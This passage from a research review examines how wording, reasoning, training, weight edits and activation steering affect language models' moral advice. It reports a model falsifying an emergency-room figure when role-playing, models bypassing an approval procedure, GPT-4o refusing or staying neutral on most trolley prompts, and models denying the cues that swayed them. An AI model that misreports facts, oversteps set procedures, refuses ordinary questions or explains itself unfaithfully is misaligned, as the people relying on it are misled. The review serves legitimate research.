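When each model judged the same original post three times, it gave differing verdicts on 8.3 per cent of posts on average, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface changes as noise. But three verdicts are more likely to include a disagreement than one new verdict is to differ from the usual one. The study's figures imply that repetition alone would change roughly 3 to 6 per cent of verdicts, so surface changes may have had a small effect beyond noise. The effect of changing the point of view is far too large to be noise.

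Much of that effect may come from the forum's language rather than the point of view. One of the two rewrites kept the first person but removed that language, for example by replacing "AITA" with "Am I at fault". It changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for the third-person version. The models may have learned from their training text how the forum's users tend to judge, and the abbreviation may prompt them to judge the same way.

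The study recorded verdicts and explanations but no forecasts. In many of the posts, the writer asks about something they have already done, which leaves little to predict. One post does involve an uncertain result. A man tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of caffeinated tea because caffeine had often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him when the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

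The new sentence doesn't change what the tea would do to her. But a man so sure of himself might seem more likely to keep pressuring her, and a model that predicted this would have a reason to judge him more harshly. Without a forecast for each version, we can't tell whether the sentence changed the models' predictions or only their judgments of him.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions, using a sample of 1,200 posts and rewrites. Originally, the models gave a verdict and then explained it. In one alternative, they explained first. In another, the instructions moved to the system prompt, which developers use to set a model's general behaviour. In a third, the models received only the post. Structured protocols, which gave the models a fixed list of verdicts, produced matching verdicts 67.6 per cent of the time. A model reached the same verdict under all three alternatives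 in only 35.7 per cent of cases.

The 35.7 per cent figure partly reflects the method. A model given only the post replied with open-ended advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time. The sample of posts was also balanced across four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. An ordinary post would therefore probably get a more consistent verdict than these figures suggest.

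Having models explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unaltered posts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5 per cent, even though the verdict still came before the explanation, so the written reasoning may not have caused the changes when models explained first. Four models trained to reason weren't much more consistent, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the same sample.

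### Irrelevant additions

Adding an irrelevant detail is a cleaner test than rewriting a post, because the detail gives the model no reason to change its forecast. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 photographs to put before moral questions. The texts describe unpleasant things such as a foul smell, pleasant things such as a picnic, or neutral things such as getting ready for work.

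Some of the questions had a clearly better answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant texts lowered the small model Llama 3.2 3B's chance of following the moral rule on these questions by more than 30 percentage points on average. But neutral and pleasant texts lowered it too, and the gap between unpleasant and neutral texts was not much more than 10 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore came from adding text, whether or not it was unpleasant. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, mostly showed no reliable change on two of the three sets of questions.

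Shaw and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer but no forecasts. The smell can't affect the victim's chances, but reading about it might still lead a model to predict that helping is less likely to do any good.

Newer models seem better at ignoring irrelevant remarks. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked one of four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, for advice about a dilemma. Remarks about the weather had no effect on the final advice, but the models responded when the user added a relevant fact, such as lacking the internet connection needed to carry out the plan.

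The order of the user's reasons also affected the advice, although it shouldn't have. Each user gave one reason for acting and one against, and swapping them reversed the advice in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the reasons came in separate messages, the models favoured the later one. Both orders gave the models the same facts, so a forecast based on all of them should have been the same. Tennant and colleagues scored how strongly each reply recommended acting but didn't record forecasts, so the order may have changed the forecasts too.

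### Leaning towards "no"

An experimenter can also keep the case the same and reverse the question. A model that says "yes" when asked whether it approves of breaking the promise should say "no" when asked whether it opposes breaking it. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no", so a model's advice could reverse when the question did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in everyday dilemmas this bias was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

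The models also showed *omission bias*, a preference for not acting, more strongly than people did. 404 Media reports that on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

The bias toward inaction and the bias toward answering "no" have different implications for forecasts. Many ethicists think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a preference for inaction can be a moral position. Changing which option counts as inaction can change the likely results. In 404 Media's example, someone whose roommate needs help is either already in a meeting or has yet to join it, and walking out of a meeting may have worse results than arriving late. By contrast, whether a model is asked about approving an act or opposing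 it, the act and its results are the same, so the model has no reason, either moral or based on its forecast, to say "no" to both. Cheung and colleagues' results cover decisions and advice, not forecasts.

They trace both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while a version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither.

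Part of the lean towards "no" may have little to do with moral judgment. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter a model's answers. A "no" could reflect a rejection of the act, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards the last option. To separate these explanations, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten newer models 20 dilemmas and varied the question, the order of the options and their labels.

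On Huang's scale, a model scores −1 if it always answers "no", both when asked if it approves and when asked if it opposes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first and about −0.49 when it listed "no" first. The average, −0.70, measures its preference for the word "no". The −0.21 difference between the first score and that average measures its preference for the last option. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Sonnet no longer showed a clear preference between accepting and rejecting what the question proposed.

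GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its yes-no score was only −0.08, but when the answers had neutral labels, it showed a preference of 0.42 for accepting whatever the question proposed. Reasoning brought Sonnet's yes-no score 0.70 closer to zero and reduced Luna's preference for accepting the proposal to 0.22.

Huang's results suggest that the largest yes-no biases arise in large part when a model has to express its judgment as one of two set words. They don't overturn Cheung and colleagues' results, because Huang tested different models and didn't measure omission bias. When the models stated a decision in their own words, they committed to one option in 97.5 per cent of replies, and those decisions correlated with their ratings of how acceptable each option was, typically at 0.87. A model can therefore have a fairly stable view of a dilemma and still answer "no"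 to both questions. That view might depend on a forecast, but Huang recorded only ratings and choices.

Huang's statistical model shows how such a view and a bias could combine:

P(greater good) = σ( (θ ± *m*) / *s* )

Here θ is the model's position on the dilemma, from −1 for following the rule to +1 for serving the greater good. The term *m* is the size of the wording's effect, which the formula adds when the wording favours the greater good and subtracts otherwise. A larger *s* makes the switch between options more gradual, and σ turns the result into a probability.

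Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If θ is 0.1, which is close to a tie, the model would advise breaking the promise 82 per cent of the time with one wording and 38 per cent with the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 per cent. Now suppose θ depends entirely on the forecast. The advice would then change almost completely between a very hopeful forecast and a very gloomy one, whatever the wording. But an experimenter who tested only close cases would still often see the wording reverse the advice.

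### Cycles and contradictions

If a model chose by expected outcomes, it would in effect give each option a value, so it could not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether breaches of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, can be ranked without such cycles. Five models, with reasoning turned off, read descriptions of two breaches at a time and chose the worse one. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented each of the 21 pairs of principles in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, description set and order.

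A set passed the basic test if a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. A stricter test also required the model to be at least 90 per cent likely to make each of those choices. Only 8 sets passed it, and 6 of them came from GPT-5.2.

A separate test allowed a model to switch between several rankings. If 90 per cent of its rankings put *x* above *y*, and 90 per cent put *y* above *z*, then at least 80 per cent must put *x* above *z*. Only 13 of the 60 sets met all such conditions.

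Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings are weak or unstable. Still, a model that decided each pair by tossing a coin would pass the basic test on only about 1 set in 400. The result is also compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that large models' preferences rarely form cycles. Each set contains 35 triples and fails if any of them forms a cycle, so 40 per cent of sets could fail even if little more than 1 per cent of triples formed cycles.

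The effect of presentation order is harder to dismiss. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of every pair changed the ranking or how the set failed to produce a consistent one. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all the descriptions and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but for three of those four, it matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. Averaging answers this way can therefore make a model's values look more consistent than they are in any one conversation.

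Wasson and colleagues recorded no forecasts, and their one-sentence descriptions left little to predict. If their results carry over to the doctor's case, the model might treat the promise as more or less important depending on the doctor's wording. The forecast could still affect the advice, but the threshold for breaking the promise would change with the wording.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in the written answers of three open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. The models answered three related questions about each scenario from a single ethical standpoint (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics). AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. For example, an answer saying that a doctor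 must keep a promise contradicts one saying that the doctor may break it. The share of contradictory pairs of answers ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the scenario and the standpoint.

These rates can exaggerate the inconsistency, because one unusual answer can contradict both of the others, making two of the three pairs inconsistent. The three questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, which may have justified some of the differences between answers.

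Contradictory advice from a utilitarian standpoint could also come from contradictory forecasts. A model might predict in one answer that the three patients will recover and in another that they won't, while applying the same principle in both. Nokhiz and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts separately, but their logical notation can distinguish claims about facts from claims about duties. By counting contradictions in each kind of claim, researchers could measure how often conflicting advice comes with conflicting predictions.

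### Noise, wording and conflicts between values

Measurement noise, the variation between repeated runs of an identical prompt, is not evidence against the view that forecasts drive a model's advice. Yamin and colleagues found that forecasts also vary between runs, so the advice may change because the forecast falls just above the decision threshold on one run and just below it on the next.

Inconsistency that comes from a real conflict between values isn't evidence against forecasts either. A model may give great and nearly equal weight to the promise and the three recoveries, so that a trivial change in wording reverses its advice. The forecast still matters, because without the prospect of recovery there would be little reason to break the promise. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording changed more verdicts on posts where a model's repeated answers already varied. The reasoning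 models they tested also rechecked their conclusions more often on the posts where verdicts were least stable. Many of the reversals they found therefore probably come from close cases.

If irrelevant wording changes a model's choice but not its forecast, that is evidence against the claim that the forecast alone determines the choice. The evidence is stronger when the case isn't close, because the wording then has to outweigh a clear preference. The hit-and-run question is one such case, but the largest shift on questions like it came from a model with only three billion parameters, and nobody measured its forecasts. Reversals between approving and opposing probably leave the forecast unchanged, but they may only show how a model turns a judgment into a "yes" or "no".

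Some inconsistency may not be a fault. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that a model may depart from any of them if recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify it and the model makes those reasons transparent. A different forecast can be such a reason. For example, a model could tell one doctor to break the promise and another to keep it because the second doctor's patients have been ill for days and the drug will probably fail.

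That defence works only if the difference the model cites changed its advice. A model could cite the longer illness when the real cause was the second doctor's wording, much as models denied the influence of cues in the experiments by Blandfort and colleagues. An experimenter could check by rewriting the second doctor's message so that those patients also fell ill only hours ago, changing nothing else. If the model still advises keeping the promise, the length of the illness didn't cause the difference in its advice to the two doctors.

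## Whether prompts, training or changes inside the model can make outcomes count

If a model predicts that the three patients will recover but still advises the doctor to keep the promise, a developer who disagrees might try to give outcomes more influence. The developer could tell the model to think about consequences before it answers, train it further, or alter its internal activity. Each method can change the model's choice, but that doesn't show that outcomes now count for more.

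Suppose, with invented figures, that a model advises breaking the promise 40 per cent of the time when the patients have a 30 per cent chance of recovery, and 60 per cent of the time when they have a 90 per cent chance. If a new prompt raises those rates to 60 and 80 per cent, the model advises breaking the promise more often, but the patients' chances still make a difference of 20 percentage points. If a different prompt changes the original rates to 10 and 60 per cent, the model advises breaking the promise less often overall, but the difference grows to 50 points, so outcomes count for much more.

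### Early attempts to add a consequence step

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) collected 12,000 short stories from crowdworkers. Each story states a norm, a situation and someone's goal, then gives an action that follows the norm, an action that breaks it, and a consequence of each. The researchers trained language models of the time to write an action that achieves the goal and either follows or breaks the norm, as instructed.

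Human judges scored the basic method 0.66 out of 1 on whether its actions fitted the instruction about the norm. Having a classifier pick the best of ten candidate actions raised the score to 0.83. The score reached 0.89 when the system also predicted consequences of the best candidate, then used the most plausible consequence to write and rank ten new actions. The consequence step added at most 0.06, because some of that gain may come from the second round of ranking.

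The score measures whether an action fits a norm, not whether it has good results. The predicted consequences may also have shown the model whether to write a moral or an immoral action. The crowdworkers mostly gave moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones, so a classifier that saw the consequences could tell the two kinds of action apart at least 98 per cent of the time. Relying on this pattern would mislead a model in a case like the doctor's, where keeping the promise may have the worse result.

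*Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) used a series of prompts instead of training. The prompts instructed the model to list everyone an act affected, consider the motives, imagine all the consequences, put itself in each person's place, assess the best and worst cases, and then judge the act. On questions about whether everyday acts are clearly wrong, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 42 to 71 per cent and GPT-4's from 78 to 86. The largest gains came from imagining each person's position and assessing the best and worst cases.

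When Sel and colleagues asked for some of the possible consequences instead of all of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by 8 per cent. Accuracy was 65 per cent when the model assessed only the best case and 62 per cent when it assessed only the worst, compared with 71 per cent when it assessed both. The range of outcomes a model considers seems to affect its judgments. But the researchers never replaced a step with unrelated text of the same length, so the extra text alone may explain part of the gain. The questions also have accepted answers and don't test whether a good outcome can outweigh a rule.

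### Thinking about the stakes, compared with restating the facts

*Principled Under Pressure*, which includes a control for the extra text, uses 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm brings some advantage. In one conversation, a model says which option a person in the scenario should choose, and in another it plays that person and makes the choice itself. In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it played Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

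The study then had models reason about what was at stake before acting, using up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. In the control condition, the models restated the situation in detail within the same limit, without evaluating it. Compared with restating, reasoning about the stakes lowered the chance of breaking the norm by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35.0 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. This moved both models' actions towards what they had judged right, and the amount of text can't explain the change. The two figures aren't comparable, because OLMo-3 finished reasoning within the limit in only 8 per cent of runs and Llama in 90 per cent.

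Reasoning reduces norm-breaking partly by bringing up the norm. Adding one sentence that named the norm to OLMo-3's restatement achieved about a third of the reduction, with a plausible range of 18 to 64 per cent. There is no clear evidence that reasoning also works by reducing the influence of the incentive to break the norm. When the study removed that incentive, reasoning still cut norm-breaking by about the same proportion in each model as before, roughly 70 per cent in Llama and 27 per cent in OLMo-3.

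In nearly all these scenarios, the option that followed the norm also did less harm, so closer attention to either harm or norms would have moved the models the same way.

### When the rule does harm

To separate harm from norms, the study added 264 scenarios in which someone who isn't there suffers a loss if the model follows a written approval procedure. The model could follow the procedure, or it could openly bypass it, which is the only way to prevent the loss and gains the model nothing. It could also log the request and contact the approver, which respects the procedure but doesn't prevent the loss in time. In every scenario, two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both rated following the procedure as more likely to harm others than bypassing it.

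The table shows how the chance of each action changed, in percentage points, when the model reasoned first.

| Model | Bypasses the rule to protect someone | Follows the rule | Contacts the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | −7.6 | +12.3 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | −5.0 | −2.2 | +7.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −29 | +22 | +7 |

Reasoning made all three models less likely to protect the absent person. The change was largest in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which bypassed the rule in 54 per cent of scenarios without reasoning and 25 per cent with it. But this test had no restatement control, and it compared a forced one-letter answer with an action the model chose after reasoning freely, so some of the 29-point fall may come from the extra text or the change of method.

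*Principled Under Pressure* concludes that deliberation leads models to follow the stated rule, whether or not the rule protects people. OLMo-3's results fit this conclusion well, because reasoning reduced its rule-breaking about as much when the rule did harm as when it prevented harm. Llama's results fit less well. Reasoning lowered its rule-breaking by 35 points in the original scenarios but by only 5 when the rule did harm, and that 5-point drop came with no increase in simply following the rule. The harm may therefore have influenced Llama's deliberation, although the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, such as length and subject.

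### Why deliberation can favour the rule

When a model reasons about the stakes, it considers the rule as well as the outcomes. Suppose that a model answering the doctor immediately predicts a 70 per cent chance that the three patients will recover, and would advise breaking the promise at anything above 60 per cent. If it reasons first, it writes that early infections respond well to the drug and raises its forecast to 80 per cent. But it also writes about patients' trust in their doctors, which raises its threshold to 90 per cent. It now advises keeping the promise, even though the higher forecast is a stronger reason to break it.

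Training may make a model more likely to treat a written approval procedure as binding when it reasons for longer. Developers reward models for following instructions, and such a procedure resembles an instruction. Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to identify the procedure.

Predicted consequences could also explain the shift towards the rule. A model that thinks about an approval procedure might predict that bypassing it would cause other harm, because the approver may have had a good reason to refuse. It might also contact the approver because it predicts a quick reply. The study recorded the models' judgments and actions without asking for their predictions, so its results don't show whether the shift came from such predictions or from deference to the rule.

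GPT-OSS-20B sometimes acted differently with and without reasoning. In 31 of these cases, its separate judgment clearly favoured one of the two actions, and in 25 of them it favoured the action taken after reasoning. The only human reviewer, who also wrote the study, preferred to bypass the rule in nine of the ten scenarios he checked. For a developer who agrees with him, asking the model to think harder would have made its choices worse.

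### Whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* (2025) compared quick answers with reasoned ones on trolley problems, taboo dilemmas and conflicts between principles for AI. Models that reasoned tended to favour "consequentialist or rule-based choices", sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy, while those that didn't stayed closer to human intuitions. Consequentialist and rule-based choices often conflict, so this finding doesn't show that reasoning makes outcomes count for more.

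Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave "decisively more utilitarian" answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Himmelreich repeated their study with four OpenAI models in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026). In the original prompt, the researchers told the model that it knew the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" A parallel prompt covered the footbridge case, in which saving the others requires pushing a man to his death. Himmelreich also tried describing the scenario in full, and asking whether the act was morally permissible instead of whether the user should do it.

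The table gives the share of "yes" answers in 100 requests, where "yes" means sacrificing one person to save more.

| Model | Trolley, original | Trolley, described | Trolley, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
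| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley problem, the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared when the prompt changed. GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers had been low mainly because it refused or took no side in 69 per cent of its replies to the original prompt. Himmelreich attributes these replies to safety training that affects how the model responds to requests for advice. With the same prompt and the same version of GPT-4o, the share of "yes" answers still fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days.

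An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so the "permissible" prompt is a different question. That difference isn't enough to defend the original trolley finding, because GPT-4o also answered "yes" every time when the prompt described the scenario. GPT-4o-mini's answers are weaker evidence that models can be utilitarian without reasoning. It kept answering "yes" to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant, so its 100 per cent result may only reflect a bias towards the word "yes".

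The footbridge finding partly held. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini chose to push the man 71 per cent of the time and o3 43 per cent, while the two models without reasoning never did. Reasoning may have led o3-mini and o3 to give more weight to the number of lives. They may also have been more willing to accept the puzzle's claim that the man's body would stop the trolley. Liu and Ditto found that people who object to pushing him tend to doubt this claim. The models were asked for the number of deaths but not for the chance that pushing would work, so their answers don't distinguish between the two explanations.

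These models are also no longer current. When Madur tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, switching reasoning on changed at most 9 per cent of verdicts, so it is unlikely to have caused a general shift towards judging by outcomes.

### Changing a priority while keeping the facts

Unlike prompts, further training changes a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and can affect whether the model acts on its moral judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Tulu 3, which Ai2 built from the same pretrained weights. Pressure widened the gap between action and judgment by 2.8 percentage points in Meta's model and by almost nothing in Tulu 3. Meta and Ai2 trained their models differently in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. As described earlier, training a model to reason about consequences made its refusals depend somewhat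 more on real danger, but also made it refuse more often.

Editing particular weights is more precise than training, if an experimenter knows which ones to edit. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, built small models that allow this. In the paper's scenario, a community group must choose between a workshop it has promised to run and another that would help more people.

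In the main experiment, one part of the model reads the description and works out how many people each workshop would help and what kind of promise the group has made. Another part scores each workshop as

score = *n* + *w*

where *n* is the number of people helped and *w* is the weight of the promise, which is zero if there is none. Training gave an ordinary promise a weight of about 12 and a formal pledge about 24. The test cases differed by at most six people, so the promise should always have won.

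Ji changed the two weights to 2.5 and 4.5. A promised workshop for three people then scored 5.5, higher than an unpromised workshop for five but lower than one for six. A formal pledge to help three people scored 7.5, higher than helping six people but lower than helping eight. The recorded choices followed this pattern.

The table shows how often the model made each choice regardless of which workshop the prompt listed first. The "gap" is how many more people the larger workshop would help.

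| Version | Keeps promise, gap 1–2 | Chooses larger group over promise, gap 3–6 | Keeps pledge, gap 1–4 | Chooses larger group over pledge, gap 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights edited | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Choice replaced by "which helps more people?" | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

After the edit, the model was as accurate as before on factual questions, scoring 98.6 per cent on which option had the stronger commitment and 95.4 per cent on which helped more people. This follows from the design, because the edit didn't change the part of the model that answers those questions. It is still a clear example of a model's choices changing while it judges outcomes as accurately as before. If a language model works similarly, better forecasts might not change its advice, because it would still give the promise too much weight for any forecast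 to matter.

In the last row of the table, the model answers the factual question about numbers whenever someone asks it to choose. It overrides promises at large gaps exactly as often as the edited model does, but it also overrides every ordinary promise at small gaps. An experimenter who tested only large gaps would wrongly conclude that the two versions weigh promises in the same way. A language model trained to favour outcomes could likewise learn to pick whichever option has the larger number.

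Giving outcomes more weight also makes errors about them matter more. Whenever the edited model wrongly kept a formal pledge at a large gap, it had misread the number of people helped, usually by confusing it with a room number. The same misreading rarely affected the unedited model's choice, because it would have kept the promise anyway. A developer who makes a model rely on its forecasts therefore also needs those forecasts to be accurate.

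Changing a network's priorities can also damage its knowledge. In an earlier experiment with a network of a few hundred weights, Ji adjusted all the weights at once in the direction that most increased choices of the larger group. The network then chose the larger group in 98 per cent of conflicts, but its accuracy at identifying the larger group fell from 100 to 85 per cent, probably because it used the same weights for both tasks. When Ji instead moved the weights equally far towards those of a second network, which had been trained to favour larger groups, the factual answers stayed accurate but the choice switched in only 25 per cent of conflicts.

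General language models probably resemble the small network more than the purpose-built model, since nobody has labelled the weights that balance promises against benefits. Ji leaves open whether an editor could find those weights. The scenarios also state how many people each workshop would help, so the experiments test how much stated outcomes count in a model's choices, rather than outcomes the model predicts itself.

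### Steering moral choices

Activation steering, by contrast, leaves a model's weights unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B shifts towards breaking a rule when a dilemma states a benefit of doing so, and Sauter and Schirmer used steering to control that shift. For each dilemma, they recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt with and without the stated benefit, and took the difference. They then averaged these differences across dilemmas to get a single direction.

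The average weighted each dilemma by how much the benefit had raised the chance of rule-breaking. If the benefit raised it from 30 to 50 per cent, the dilemma had a weight of 0.2. If the chance stayed the same or fell, the weight was zero. The researchers made separate directions in the same way for the emotional and relational variations, and tested all three on 32 new dilemmas.

Adding the direction made the model break rules more often, and subtracting it reduced the shift to zero or below. Steering lowered the model's scores on general tests by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Telling the model to disregard the benefit reduced the shift even more than subtracting the direction did, but telling it to emphasise the benefit had less effect than adding the direction.

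The direction probably represents more than a forecast, because the two versions of a dilemma differ in length, emphasis and how strongly they hint at an answer, as well as in the outcomes they describe. It may largely represent a readiness to break rules, since the weighting favoured dilemmas where the model moved towards breaking the rule. Testing the direction on dilemmas where keeping the rule has the better result would help to show whether it represents this readiness or gives outcomes more influence. Adding it should make the model keep the rule more often in those dilemmas if it gives outcomes more influence, but break the rule if it represents rule-breaking.

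In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) derived directions for other moral ideas (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They did this by comparing the models' internal activity on scenarios about each idea. Steering along a direction shifted the models' moral answers predictably. This shows that models represent different kinds of moral concern in a form that can affect their answers, but the directions describe the kind of wrong an act involves, not its consequences.

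### Why steering a choice doesn't identify its normal cause

Suppose an experimenter finds that shifting a model's activations along some direction raises the chance that it advises the doctor to break the promise from 50 to 80 per cent. The shift might have made the model predict a better outcome for the three patients, give less weight to the promise, or simply produce the word "break" more often. The increase alone doesn't show which of these happened.

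Asking the model for a forecast during steering would help explain why its advice changes. If the advice changes but the model's forecast of the patients' chance of recovery stays at 70 per cent, steering probably changed something other than the forecast. If the forecast rises too, the direction might still have affected the forecast and the advice separately.

Even a direction that changed only the forecast might not show how the model normally chooses. Applying it strongly can produce internal activity that never occurs in ordinary use, and the model may then behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Ji similarly distinguishes changing a behaviour from finding the computation that originally produced it. Ji cites earlier research in which a method that seemed to locate facts in a model didn't predict which layer was best to edit.

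Sobotka and colleagues came closer to steering a forecast. They altered models' internal predictions about an opponent in simple games, which had a weak effect on the models' choices. A moral version could use the two messages from earlier, in which the three patients have been ill for either hours or days. The experimenter would find the internal activity that carries the forecast, record it while the model reads the favourable message, and substitute it while the model reads the unfavourable one. Both values would occur in ordinary use, so the change would be no larger than a natural difference between patients.

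The copied activity should raise the model's forecast for the patients to about the level the favourable message produces, without changing its statements about the duty to keep promises. If the advice then changes almost as much as it does between the two original messages, the internal forecast normally accounts for most of that difference. If the forecast rises but the advice barely changes, the model predicts the better outcome for the patients but gives it little weight.
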